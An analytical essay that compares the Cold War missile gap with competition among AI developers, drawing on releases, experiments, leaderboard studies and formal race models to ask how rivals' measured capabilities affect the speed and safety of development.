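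American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. By summer, better photographs had revealed the first real ICBM complexes and ruled out many suspected ones. On 21 September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers (*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961, reprinted by the State Department's Office of the Historian). They now expected 75 to 125 by mid-1963, a range that included the true number. The Air Force still dissented, expecting about 250.

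The new estimate was top secret, but four days later Alsop, who had done much to publicise the gap, leaked its main finding in The Washington Post. By then the United States had about ten ICBMs for every Soviet one.

### What the United States built

By January 1961, the outgoing Eisenhower administration had set a goal of 540 Minuteman missiles, a new ICBM based in underground silos, by mid-1964. It had also authorised 19 Polaris submarines with 16 missiles each. Within weeks, Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, decided to speed up five of the submarines and proposed doubling the capacity to produce Minuteman. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, a newspaper reported around the same time, apparently from a briefing by McNamara, that the missile gap was unlikely to appear.

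A few days after the September estimate, McNamara, in *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963-1967*, sent Kennedy a much longer-term plan:

| American missiles | Mid-1961 | Planned for mid-1964 | Planned for mid-1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman | 0 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Older ICBMs (Atlas and Titan) | 42 | 249 | 231 |
| Polaris | 80 | 288 | 656 |
| **Total** | **122** | **1,137** | **1,887** |

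Eisenhower's figure of 540 Minutemen and McNamara's of 1,000 are for different years, so they are not directly comparable. For mid-1964, McNamara's plan had only 60 more Minutemen than Eisenhower's. The correction therefore barely changed the near-term build-up, and McNamara proposed to keep building for years afterwards.

McNamara knew about the new count, since his memo put the Soviet force at 25 to 50 launchers. But he had sent the Air Force a draft in August, before the September estimate, and he based the size of the American force mainly on a list of places the United States might need to attack in 1967. The list had 200 targets in cities, a number that did not depend on how many missiles the Soviets had. It also had between 450 and 1,300 ICBM sites, most of them hardened, although McNamara admitted there was no evidence that the Soviets were hardening their missiles. He added that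 the United States had no intention of letting the Soviets seriously outnumber it in ICBMs.

Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military representative, told the president in a memo of 13 November, *FY 1963 Defense Budget Issues*, that most of his advisers thought the planned forces were larger than purely military reasons could justify, especially after the new intelligence. Taylor also passed on political worries that a larger American force might lead the Soviets to build more, and that the public might object to a smaller one because many Americans believed that security required ever more missiles. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, and the Bureau of the Budget argued for cuts in the missile programme but lost.

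The budget director, Kermit Gordon, tried again in December 1963. By then McNamara's main test was whether the United States, after absorbing a Soviet attack, could still kill 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Gordon (1963), in *Additional adjustments in the Minuteman program*, pointed out that under expected conditions American forces could do this in 1969 without any Minuteman missiles. Under pessimistic assumptions, 950 were almost enough. He listed the difficulty of getting Congress and the public to accept a military budget with no further build-up in strategic forces among the arguments against his position.

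McNamara eventually stopped at 1,000 Minuteman missiles, below the 1,200 he was still planning in 1963. His *Recommended FY68–72 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* proposed keeping the number at 1,000 while fitting 400 of the missiles with several warheads each.

### Reaction, own needs or politics

The scare itself fits the action-reaction pattern well. Bird and Bird report that the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. Officials were reacting to what they believed the Soviets had, which was much more frightening than what the Soviets actually had.

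The years after the correction are harder to explain, because officials responding only to the current Soviet force would have cut their plans. McNamara's target list suggests that they were responding to the force they expected in 1967, which is still a kind of reaction. This explanation is hard to disprove, because an official can always replace a discredited count with a worrying forecast. But the Soviets were building more launchers. They had 91 by mid-1963, and a later American estimate, published by the Office of the Historian, forecast 205 to 235 for mid-1964.

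The United States built part of its missile force to be able to destroy Soviet cities after being attacked, and it would have wanted that ability however few missiles the Soviets had. Gordon's figures suggest that this required far fewer than 1,000 Minutemen. Uncertainty about the future didn't require that many either, at least by McNamara's account. He was expanding Minuteman production to more than 60 a month and was confident of detecting a larger Soviet programme in time to respond, so he could have ordered fewer missiles and kept the factories ready. Domestic politics is therefore a likely reason for at least some of the last few hundred missiles, and both Taylor and Gordon recorded political pressure in private memos at the time.

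The correction may still have prevented an even larger build-up. The Air Force wanted to order 600 more Minutemen in the 1963 budget, and McNamara proposed 100. The services wanted 3,569 missiles of all kinds by 1967, nearly twice his total. Bird and Bird credit the new intelligence with giving the government its first rational basis for its weapons orders in over seven years. But McNamara relied mostly on a different argument. On middling assumptions, his force and the services' larger one would each destroy 79 percent of Soviet urban industry in 1967, and the larger force would cost about $10 billion more. That argument would have been persuasive even if the Soviets had had more missiles, so the true count probably deserves only part of the credit.

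### Wohlstetter's challenge

Many critics of American nuclear policy took the missile gap as typical. They thought the United States regularly overestimated the Soviets, built too much, and so forced the Soviets to build more. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested the claim of regular overestimation by comparing 51 forecasts made by defense secretaries between 1962 and 1971 with what the Soviets actually deployed. The middle of the forecast range was too high in only two cases, and even the top was too high in only nine. Not counting launchers already under construction, the Soviets added about three times as many ICBMs as the middle forecasts implied.

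The missile gap also referred only to ICBMs. American analysts overestimated the number of Soviet ICBMs but underestimated the number of shorter-range missiles, which were aimed mainly at Europe. Wohlstetter calculated that by 1963 the two errors roughly cancelled out. He thought public embarrassment over the gap had helped push later forecasts too low.

He also doubted that overestimating a rival must lead a country to build more. Suppose a missile defence could stop 50 missiles. It would halve the damage from an attack by 100 but make little difference against 1,000, so a government that expected 1,000 might not build it. McNamara made a similar argument against a large missile defence. In Richardson's equations, by contrast, a rival's build-up can only increase one's own.

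Wohlstetter's count refutes the claim that the United States always overestimated, but it is weaker evidence about how the two sides influenced each other. The 51 forecasts overlap, and many missed the same Soviet build-up, so they don't amount to 51 separate mistakes. American planners also didn't always rely on the middle forecast. The Defense Department's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966) shows that the Soviets were then deploying hardened ICBMs faster than the intelligence forecast, but no faster than the "higher than expected" case the Pentagon used for planning.

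The Soviet build-up might itself have been a reaction to the American one, as some of Kennedy's advisers had feared. By October 1972 the Soviets had about 1,527 ICBM launchers, according to a CIA paper reproduced by The Black Vault. That was well above the 1,000 American Minutemen, which counts against the view that the Soviets only wanted to catch up. But by then the United States was adding warheads instead of missiles, and those don't show up in a count of launchers.

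Paul C. Warnke, a former Pentagon official, answered Wohlstetter in 1975 by comparing the United States and the Soviet Union to "apes on a treadmill". *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, by his grandson (Warnke, 2019), explains that Paul Warnke thought each side copied the other's weapons. The United States had responded to Soviet missile defences with defences of its own and with multiple warheads, and the Soviets had begun to do the same.

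Scholars still disagree about the action-reaction account of arms races. The National Institute for Public Policy's *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* concludes that history since the late 1960s disproves this account, which opponents of modernising America's nuclear forces still use. Gray's *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982) accepts Wohlstetter's view that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, but describes each country as "almost desperately attentive" to the other's programmes. Both observations can be true, since a government may watch its rival closely and still respond late, differently or not at all.

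### How AI differs from missiles

A company can test a rival's AI model on the day it is released, whereas American analysts couldn't test Soviet missiles and, before satellites, couldn't count the launchers. An error as large as estimating 150 when the true number was 4 would be hard to sustain about released models, although people still dispute how far Chinese models are behind American ones.

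Internal models are more like the Soviet launchers. If a chief executive boasted of an unreleased model far ahead of everyone else's, as Khrushchev boasted of his missiles, rivals couldn't test it. Finding no sign of the model would prove little while most of the company's work was hidden. Outside evaluators with good access could check such a claim, roughly as the satellites checked Khrushchev's. Their findings would also have to reach the public, preferably not through a leak.

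Software can also be copied quickly. McNamara thought he could wait for evidence of a larger Soviet programme because both countries needed years to build missiles. A hardened Minuteman took about 26 months from order to deployment. A developer that has trained a better model can soon run as many copies as its chips allow, so a rival that waits for proof may have much less time to respond. That gives governments a reason to act on forecasts of a rival's AI before they can check them, even though American officials misjudged Soviet missiles mostly because of forecasts.

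## Whether AI developers and governments react to rivals' measured capability

Historians can compare McNamara's plans from before and after US estimates of Soviet missiles fell, because his memos are now public. AI companies keep most of their training plans secret, so outsiders have to rely on what companies and governments did after a rival published a strong result, on contests and experiments, and on mathematical models.

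### Three releases

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that R1's published scores in mathematics and science were about level with those of OpenAI's o1. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1-preview. Share prices barely moved for several days, although the scores were public. Between 24 and 27 January, Nvidia lost 17 percent of its value. Investors apparently concluded that AI companies would need fewer chips if good models were so cheap to train.

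On 27 January, Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry, and Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, four days later, but it had announced the model in December and planned to launch it around the end of January, so R1 can't have moved the date by much. A bigger change came in August 2025, when OpenAI published the weights of two models so that anyone could run them. Taboga sees this partly as a response to cheap open models from China, though Meta and Google had published open models before R1.

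Several governments responded by restricting the use of DeepSeek. Australia banned its products from federal systems on 4 February, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction in July. In June, American senators introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using AI made by foreign adversaries, but Congress had not passed it by August 2026. These measures addressed concerns about security and dependence on China, and they didn't make anyone develop AI faster.

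Spending on chips kept growing. Nvidia's revenue was $44 billion from February to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same months of 2026. Taboga argues that cheaper AI led people to use much more of it. But companies frightened of DeepSeek would also have bought more chips, so the increase is consistent with both explanations.

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it took first place on Arena's user-vote leaderboard. Two weeks later, The Information and The Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He wanted them to concentrate on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal, and he postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said the company had been working on the model for many months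 and that the code red wasn't the reason for launching it that week.

The memo is good evidence that a rival's success changed what OpenAI's staff worked on, because postponing advertising was costly. It is weaker evidence about the pace of training, because most of Altman's requests concerned the product. OpenAI might have been just as alarmed at losing users to Google even if nobody had published a ranking.

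Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It came third on the Artificial Analysis index with 57 points, and Moonshot said it was comparable to the best American models. Chow wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026) that America's lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks". But American and British government testers judged that K3 was probably closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities (Chris McGuire, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026).

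*Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) and *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (The Straits Times, 2026) describe Washington's quick responses. Most of these responses had earlier origins. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) describes some of them, including a memo from May.

| July 2026 | What happened after K3 | What had come before |
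|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Axios reported that K3 had revived efforts inside the administration to ban Chinese models | Some officials had already tried to impose bans in practice |
| 22 July | Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and distilling Claude Fable | Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distillation in February, and the May memo had reaffirmed the chip ban |
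| The same week | Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and the Commerce Department said it was investigating Chinese companies' use of the chips | Officials had spent months examining a loophole in the chip rules |
| Within days of K3's release | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | Anthropic must have started training Opus 5 well before K3 appeared |

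K3 clearly gave supporters of restrictions an opportunity to push for them, but they already had the idea, and not everyone in Trump's circle agreed with them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, wrote that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop". In Richardson's equations, a side that feels threatened builds more itself, whereas the proposed sanctions and chip controls would raise the rival's costs. A government can therefore react strongly without making its own country's developers go any faster.

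Opus 5 looks like a more direct answer to K3. Some commentators suspect that American companies keep finished models in reserve and release them when a rival catches up, though Taboga notes that no public evidence confirms it. Coincidence is also quite likely when companies release models so often. Suppose three rivals each launch an important model every eight weeks, without paying any attention to one another. The chance that at least one of them launches within two weeks of any given date is

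1 − (6/8)³ = 58%

A launch soon after a rival's is therefore weak evidence that the company was reacting to it. Even if it was, the company may have only chosen its launch date in response, without hurrying the training.

### What a rival's score does to a company's value

Investors' reactions are easier to date than companies' plans. Before K3, Zhipu AI (Z.ai) had the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index. Its shares fell 35 percent between 15 and 17 July, and those of MiniMax, another Chinese developer, fell 17 percent. Nvidia's shares fell less than 5 percent this time.

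Taboga warns against treating these falls as effects of K3 alone, because chip stocks were also falling and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating. But general bad news doesn't easily explain the differences between companies. Alibaba, which also publishes open models, lost less than 1 percent. Taboga's explanation is that Alibaba has many other businesses, while Zhipu and MiniMax depend on selling access to models that K3 could replace.

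A company like Zhipu may lose a third of its value in two days because of a rival's release, which gives it a strong reason to care about rivals' scores. The loss doesn't show what Zhipu did next, and a company that has just lost that much value may be less able to speed up.

### A race between strangers

In an experiment, researchers can show people exactly what a rival has done and record how they respond. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and had them race in pairs, each playing a company. The game resembles the SAFE/UNSAFE game Han's team studied earlier.

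In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward by 1.5 steps and earned them more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner who had played unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

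The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, and they expected people's general willingness to take risks to predict their choices. Neither prediction held. A group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which the researchers added later, did play unsafe somewhat more often than the other two. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the tables and the discussion agree on this one.)

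The rules may explain why maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent led to such similar behavior. If a race lasts nine rounds, which is the average, and the rival always plays safe, a player who also plays safe throughout earns 9 points and half the prize, for a total of 59. A player who plays unsafe just once wins the race and earns 110.4 points if there is no setback. The chance of a setback is a ninth of the maximum risk, or 10 percent when the maximum is 90 percent. That player can therefore expect about 99 points when the maximum risk is 90 percent and about 103 when it is 60 percent, so the incentive to play unsafe once was almost the same in both groups.

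After the predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people copied their rivals. In the fullest regression, for a player who had just played safe, a rival's unsafe choice in the previous round had a coefficient of 0.61 (p = 0.002). That would raise a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe to 65 percent. A regression of the type the researchers had registered in advance gives a coefficient of only 0.28 (p = 0.057), which would raise the same 50 percent chance to 57 percent.

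The evidence about falling behind is less consistent than the paper's title suggests. The effect of being ahead depends on what both players did in the previous round, and adding up the coefficients in the fullest regression gives these estimates:

| Who played unsafe in the previous round | Change in a player's odds of playing unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Neither player | −26% |
| Only the rival | −8% |
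| Only the player | +19% |
| Both players | +23% |

When both players have played safe, the one who is behind is more likely to switch to unsafe play, as the title implies. This result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance when the regression leaves out how each player began. When both have played unsafe, the leader is more likely to continue, possibly because people who like to play unsafe tend to get ahead, so the leader is often the more reckless of the two.

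Strangers in an online game have no common investors or suppliers, so shared influences are a less likely reason for them to behave alike than for real companies. The regression can't always show which player influenced the other, because each has been responding to the other since the first round. Still, the players' interaction probably caused the similarity, unless all players chose unsafe play more often as the race went on.

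The result is harder to apply to AI companies. Every player in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show how much rivalry adds to a player's own reasons for hurrying. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it. The stronger finding concerns the rival's conduct, which players could see in every round, while AI companies see each other's scores but seldom see which safety tests a rival skipped. The weaker finding, about being ahead or behind, corresponds most closely to a published capability comparison.

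### Leaderboards in prediction contests

Kaggle is a website where teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from a set of data, such as which customers will buy insurance. A live leaderboard shows every team's best score so far. *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020) studied 57 Kaggle contests with an average prize of about $30,000. It estimated how teams decide whether to continue or quit, then simulated the same contests without a leaderboard. In the simulations, hiding the leaderboard reduced the number of submissions by about 21 percent and the best score by 1.7 percent.

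They also ran 44 contests for students, because simulations depend on their assumptions, and showed a leaderboard in a randomly chosen half. The contests with a leaderboard again had more submissions and better top scores. Because of the random assignment, this is strong evidence that showing competitors where they stand can make them work harder.

The leaderboard doesn't have this effect on everyone. In the 57 contests, teams were more likely to quit when they fell further behind the leader, although this was mostly true of weaker teams. When someone improved the top score substantially, teams that went on to finish in the top ten made about 5 percent more submissions, while the rest made about 4 percent fewer. This comparison slightly overstates the top teams' response, since extra submissions may be what put them in the top ten. The pattern resembles the earlier example of a developer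 that sprints when the gap is narrow but not when it is wide. In about a fifth of the simulated contests, the leaderboard lowered the best score.

AI companies would probably respond less strongly to rivals' results than Kaggle teams do. A Kaggle team gains little from a slightly better prediction unless it improves the team's place, whereas an AI company can sell a better model even if its rank stays the same. A team can also respond within days, at an estimated average cost of $171 per submission. A company that wants a new frontier model has to find chips and money first, and then wait months.

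### Where AI developers improve

In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) looked for a similar response among AI developers. They began with a mathematical model in which developers divide their investment among skills, such as coding and creative writing, to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible.

In a model of this kind, an improvement is worth most when two rivals are close. On the Elo scale, which leaderboards borrowed from chess, a gain of 10 points raises an AI model's chance of beating an equal rival from 50 to 51.4 percent. Against a rival 400 points stronger, the same gain raises it only from 9.1 to 9.6 percent. So a developer that cared only about winning such comparisons would put more effort into close contests, unless improving elsewhere took much less effort.

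They then examined Arena's ratings from March 2024 to September 2026. For 12 developers with enough releases, they compared how far each had trailed the leader in a skill with how much its next model improved. On average, a developer that was 10 points further behind improved by 4.8 points more. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12. Over roughly the same period, the field became more crowded, and the gap between the top model and the tenth shrank by 53 percent.

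Raman and colleagues found that developers mainly caught up in subjects where they themselves were weak, rather than where a rival was unusually strong. A developer can be 10 points further behind in mathematics because a rival has become 10 points better or because its own model is 10 points worse. Only improvement after a rival's gain would be good evidence that the developer was reacting to the rival. A company with no rivals would also work on its weakest subjects, since customers complain about them and the easy improvements are still available.

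Raman and colleagues don't claim that leaderboards caused the pattern. Their results seem to fit the own-needs explanation slightly better than the action-reaction one, at least for which skills developers choose to improve. The results don't cover total spending, so a company could increase its whole budget because of a rival while spending the money on its own weaknesses.

### A model that divides up the hurry

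The economist Li Gan (2026) tried to quantify the total in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models three companies during a "takeoff", the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time but delays the rewards.

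In the baseline, the companies use half their computing power for capability research, complete the takeoff in 18 months and face a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If they all used the same share, chosen to maximise their joint profits, that share would be 0.06 percent, the takeoff would take 69 months and the risk would be about 6 percent.

Gan explains the difference by asking how much safer one more month of delay must make the takeoff before a company will accept it. He measures safety by the *cumulative hazard*, H, which adds up the danger in every month and gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). The reduction in H that a racing company requires for each month of delay is

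Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future rewards, κ measures how much arriving early helps a company win the main commercial prize, and π is that prize's share of the industry's total value. In the baseline, N is 3, r is 0.25 percent, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5. The requirement then has three parts:

| Reason to hurry | Reduction in hazard required per month |
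|---|---|
| Impatience: rewards are worth less if they come later | 0.25% |
| Harm imposed on others: each company counts only a third of the danger it creates | 0.50% |
| Contest: arriving before rivals improves a company's chance of the prize | 7.50% |
| **Total** | **8.25%** |

Companies that set a common pace would require only 0.25 percent, because they would take all the danger into account and gain nothing from overtaking one another. Competition therefore accounts for about 94 percent of the difference.

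The contest's share of the extra *risk* is less clear, because harm to others multiplies the contest's effect. A company that counts only a third of the danger will take larger risks for the same prize. The contest's share therefore depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the harm to others first. He also repeated the calculation with a full-speed risk of 25 percent.

| Full-speed risk of catastrophe | Contest's share if removed first | If removed second | Average |
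|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

Gan calculated these shares from assumptions, not from measurements of real companies. He took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research. Impatience and harm to others could explain only 0.75 of the 8.25 percent that this speed implied, so he set the strength of the contest to supply the remaining 7.5 percent.

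That matters a lot here because the model leaves out revenue from customers during the takeoff. Suppose each month of delay also cost a company 2.5 percent of its value in lost sales, whatever its rivals did. Its impatience would rise from 0.25 to 2.75 percent a month. Three times that is 8.25 percent, so the companies would hurry exactly as much without any contest. The hurry that Gan attributes to rivalry could therefore come from the companies' own need for revenue.

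Even then, the companies would go faster than they would jointly choose, since each would still ignore two-thirds of the danger it creates. With impatience at 2.75 percent, Gan's equations imply that a jointly chosen pace would lengthen the takeoff to about 37 months and cut the risk from 75 to 33 percent. Companies can therefore endanger one another by going too fast even if none of them reacts to the others.

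The model also predicts that if one company cut its capability research to 0.06 percent of its computing power, the level that is best for the group, the others would reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent. They would not respond to a very small cut. If the prize were smaller, they would speed up rather than slow down, and nobody has measured the size of the prize. The baseline also doesn't work for people who think AI is fairly safe, because if the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, no contest of any strength makes companies settle on using half their computing power for capability research.

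### How much reaction the evidence can establish

The student contests are the best evidence that a published ranking causes people to work harder, because only they varied the ranking at random. They can't show how large the effect would be at a company with customers to serve. The three releases show that real companies and governments react in limited ways. Within days or weeks, a rival's success changed what OpenAI's staff worked on and which restrictions American officials were willing to push for. The race experiment makes it likely that people copy a rival's corner-cutting when they can see it. Arena's ratings and Gan's model are consistent with either a strong reaction or very little.

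This evidence does not show whether a rival's score makes a company train its next model sooner or spend more on it. A company's dated plans could show this. Anthropic has already shared data on its computing power and its forecasts for a future model with METR. An evaluator with similar access could compare a company's training budget just before K3's release with its budget a month later. The evaluator would also need to check months without a surprising release from a rival, since AI companies often raise their budgets anyway.

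## Whether knowing a rival's capability makes a race more dangerous

Learning that a rival is close behind might change how carefully a company works, even if its budget stays the same. Several mathematical models isolate this effect by fixing each side's capability and letting each side choose only how much safety to give up to win.

### A race that the better performer always wins

The later models build on the one in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). In its simplest form, two teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works without a disaster. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser, where e is enmity. A disaster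 leaves both with 0.

Suppose both teams know that the leader's capability is greater by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with a safety level below s − D, so winning is worth at most s − D to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Undercutting the leader therefore pays if

s − D > (1 − e)s, or s > D/e

The leader chooses a safety level of D/e, capped at 1, because this is the highest level at which it still wins the race. A lower level would increase the risk without improving its chance of winning.

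With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, D/e is 0.4. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Its payoff would also be just under 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would get by losing. If the leader chooses 0.4, the follower gets 0.2 by losing and no more than that by winning, so it has no reason to undercut the leader.

| Enmity (lead of 0.2) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
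|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The same lead can therefore be almost useless or completely sufficient, depending on how much the follower minds losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) proposes that companies make losing less painful by promising in advance to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If enmity is 1 and the winner must give half its profits to causes that all the companies value as highly as their own success, enmity effectively falls to 0.5 and the risk falls from 80 to 60 percent. If the companies value the causes less, the risk falls by less.

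### Why Armstrong and colleagues found information dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also asked how the risk depends on what the teams know. In their model, each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. The more capable team usually wins when μ is large, but when μ is small, a team can easily make up for lower capability by cutting corners on safety.

If nobody knows any capability, including its own, both teams choose the same safety level, μ/2e, up to 1. If each knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x/(1 + e), again up to 1. If both know everything, the leader chooses D/e. Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives the following risks:

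| Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know whether it is far ahead or far behind has little to gain from a small cut in safety. But AI developers test their own models, so they can't be this ignorant. The realistic comparison is between the last two columns.

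When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can be careful. Only weak teams take big risks, and they win only if their rivals are weak too. When both capabilities are public, two strong teams will also take big risks if their capabilities are close. As the maximum capability, μ, grows, two teams become unlikely to be close, but much less likely to both be weak. With enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 4, making capabilities public nearly triples the risk, from 8 to 23 percent.

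Armstrong and colleagues called this "the curse of too much information", but their formulas include an exception. With enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, public information cuts the risk from 56 to 42 percent. Almost every team in this case is weak enough to take risks when it doesn't know its rival's capability, but when capabilities are public, a modest lead is enough to make the leader careful.

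Public information is more dangerous when more teams compete, because the top two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams competing alone. With an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the risk of disaster rises from 42 percent with two teams to 67 percent with five.

### When a small lead no longer wins for certain

In that model, the slightest advantage guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a Journal of Conflict Resolution article, allow for luck. They describe two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. If one state is ahead by k in net performance, meaning capability minus safety, its chance of winning is

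1 / (1 + exp(−mk))

where m is decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 3, a lead of 0.1 wins 57 percent of the time. At 10 it wins 73 percent of the time, and as m grows without limit, the model becomes the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

For two equally capable states that know they are equal, the result is simple. Giving up a little safety, δ, raises a state's chance of winning by mδ/4. Winning instead of losing is worth es, so the state gains mδes/4. But half the time it would have won anyway, and it now wins with less safety, which costs δ/2. The gain and the cost balance when

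s = 2 / (me)

With enmity of 0.9, equal rivals are completely safe up to a decisiveness of about 2.2. At 6, they choose a safety level of only 0.37. For unequal rivals, the model's equations need a numerical solution. These are the risks with enmity of 0.9 when both states know the gap:

| Decisiveness | Equal rivals | Leader ahead by 0.5 | Leader ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 17% | 9% |
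| 6 | 63% | 46% | 10% |
| 10 | 78% | 53% | 9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 44% | 0% |

Publication therefore leads rivals to compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but to cut safety sharply if they learn that they are close. When enmity is this high, the calming effect comes almost entirely from the leader. At a decisiveness of 6, a follower that is 1 behind in capability chooses a safety level of about 0.3, even lower than in an equal race, and the risk is small only because the follower seldom wins.

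For capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was safer on average than private information when decisiveness was below 6, and more dangerous when it was above 6. Their explanation is that close rivals quickly become more careful as luck starts to matter, while states that can't see each other adjust more slowly. They concluded that openness helps early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and is harmful near the end.

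The model's formula for private information seems to contain a mistake. It bases a state's chance of winning on the gap in capability, although the model's rules base it on the gap in net performance, which is narrower because more capable states spend more on safety. The formula therefore understates the role of luck and makes the states too reckless. At a decisiveness of 6, it gives a state with a capability of 1.32 a safety level of about 0.75. If its rivals follow the formula, that state would do better with 0.85.

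A rough numerical solution that follows the model's rules, using six evenly spaced capabilities, gives these average risks:

| Decisiveness | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 18% |
| 6 | 36% | 44% |
| Unlimited | 49% | 49% |

The published formula gives 44 percent for private information at a decisiveness of 6, which is why public information appeared to become the more dangerous condition at that level. In the corrected figures, it is already more dangerous at 3. The two effects do follow from the model, as does the finding that equal rivals become more reckless as decisiveness rises. But the claim that publication is safer in less decisive races needs a new calculation, covering other levels of enmity and other ranges of capability, before anyone bases a disclosure policy on it.

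Emery-Xu and colleagues also give historical examples of the two effects. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, which showed everyone that it was slightly ahead, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not start a race to match them. Most countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

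The missile gap is their example of danger from private information. They suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the American build-up by credibly revealing how few missiles it had, but the build-up continued after American officials learned the true number. The cases illustrate how the model's forces might work, but not how often they do, because a theorist can usually find one case for each cell of a two-by-two table.

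### When the loser's system can also cause a disaster

The basic model counts only the winner's precautions, but a developer that is about to lose may already have run dangerous experiments. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making overall safety a weighted average, with a weight of γ on the winner's safety level and 1 − γ on the loser's. Setting γ to 1 gives the basic model, and setting it to 0.5 makes the two safety levels count equally.

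This makes a wide gap much less reassuring. At a decisiveness of 6, a leader ahead by 1 takes every precaution and the follower takes few. If only the winner's system is dangerous, the risk is 10 percent. If both systems count equally and neither competitor changes its behaviour, overall safety is the average of 1 and 0.3, and the risk rises to 35 percent.

Each side also takes fewer precautions, because they slow it down as much as before but can no longer secure a safe outcome by themselves. For equal rivals, the earlier safety level is multiplied by γ + (1 − e)(1 − γ), which is 0.55 when enmity (e) is 0.9 and both sides count equally (γ = 0.5). At a decisiveness of 6, this raises the risk between them from 63 to 80 percent.

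The states in this model can't leave the race. If they could, a dangerous loser might give them a reason to leave. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, describes two sides that each decide whether to build superintelligence at all. If neither builds, nothing happens. Suppose winning is worth 1, a disaster is worth −9 and each developer has the same chance, p, of building an AI it can't control. If a side expects its rival to hold back, building alone is worth (1 − p) − 9p, which is positive only if p is below 10 percent. If p is above 10 percent, that side would rather hold back too.

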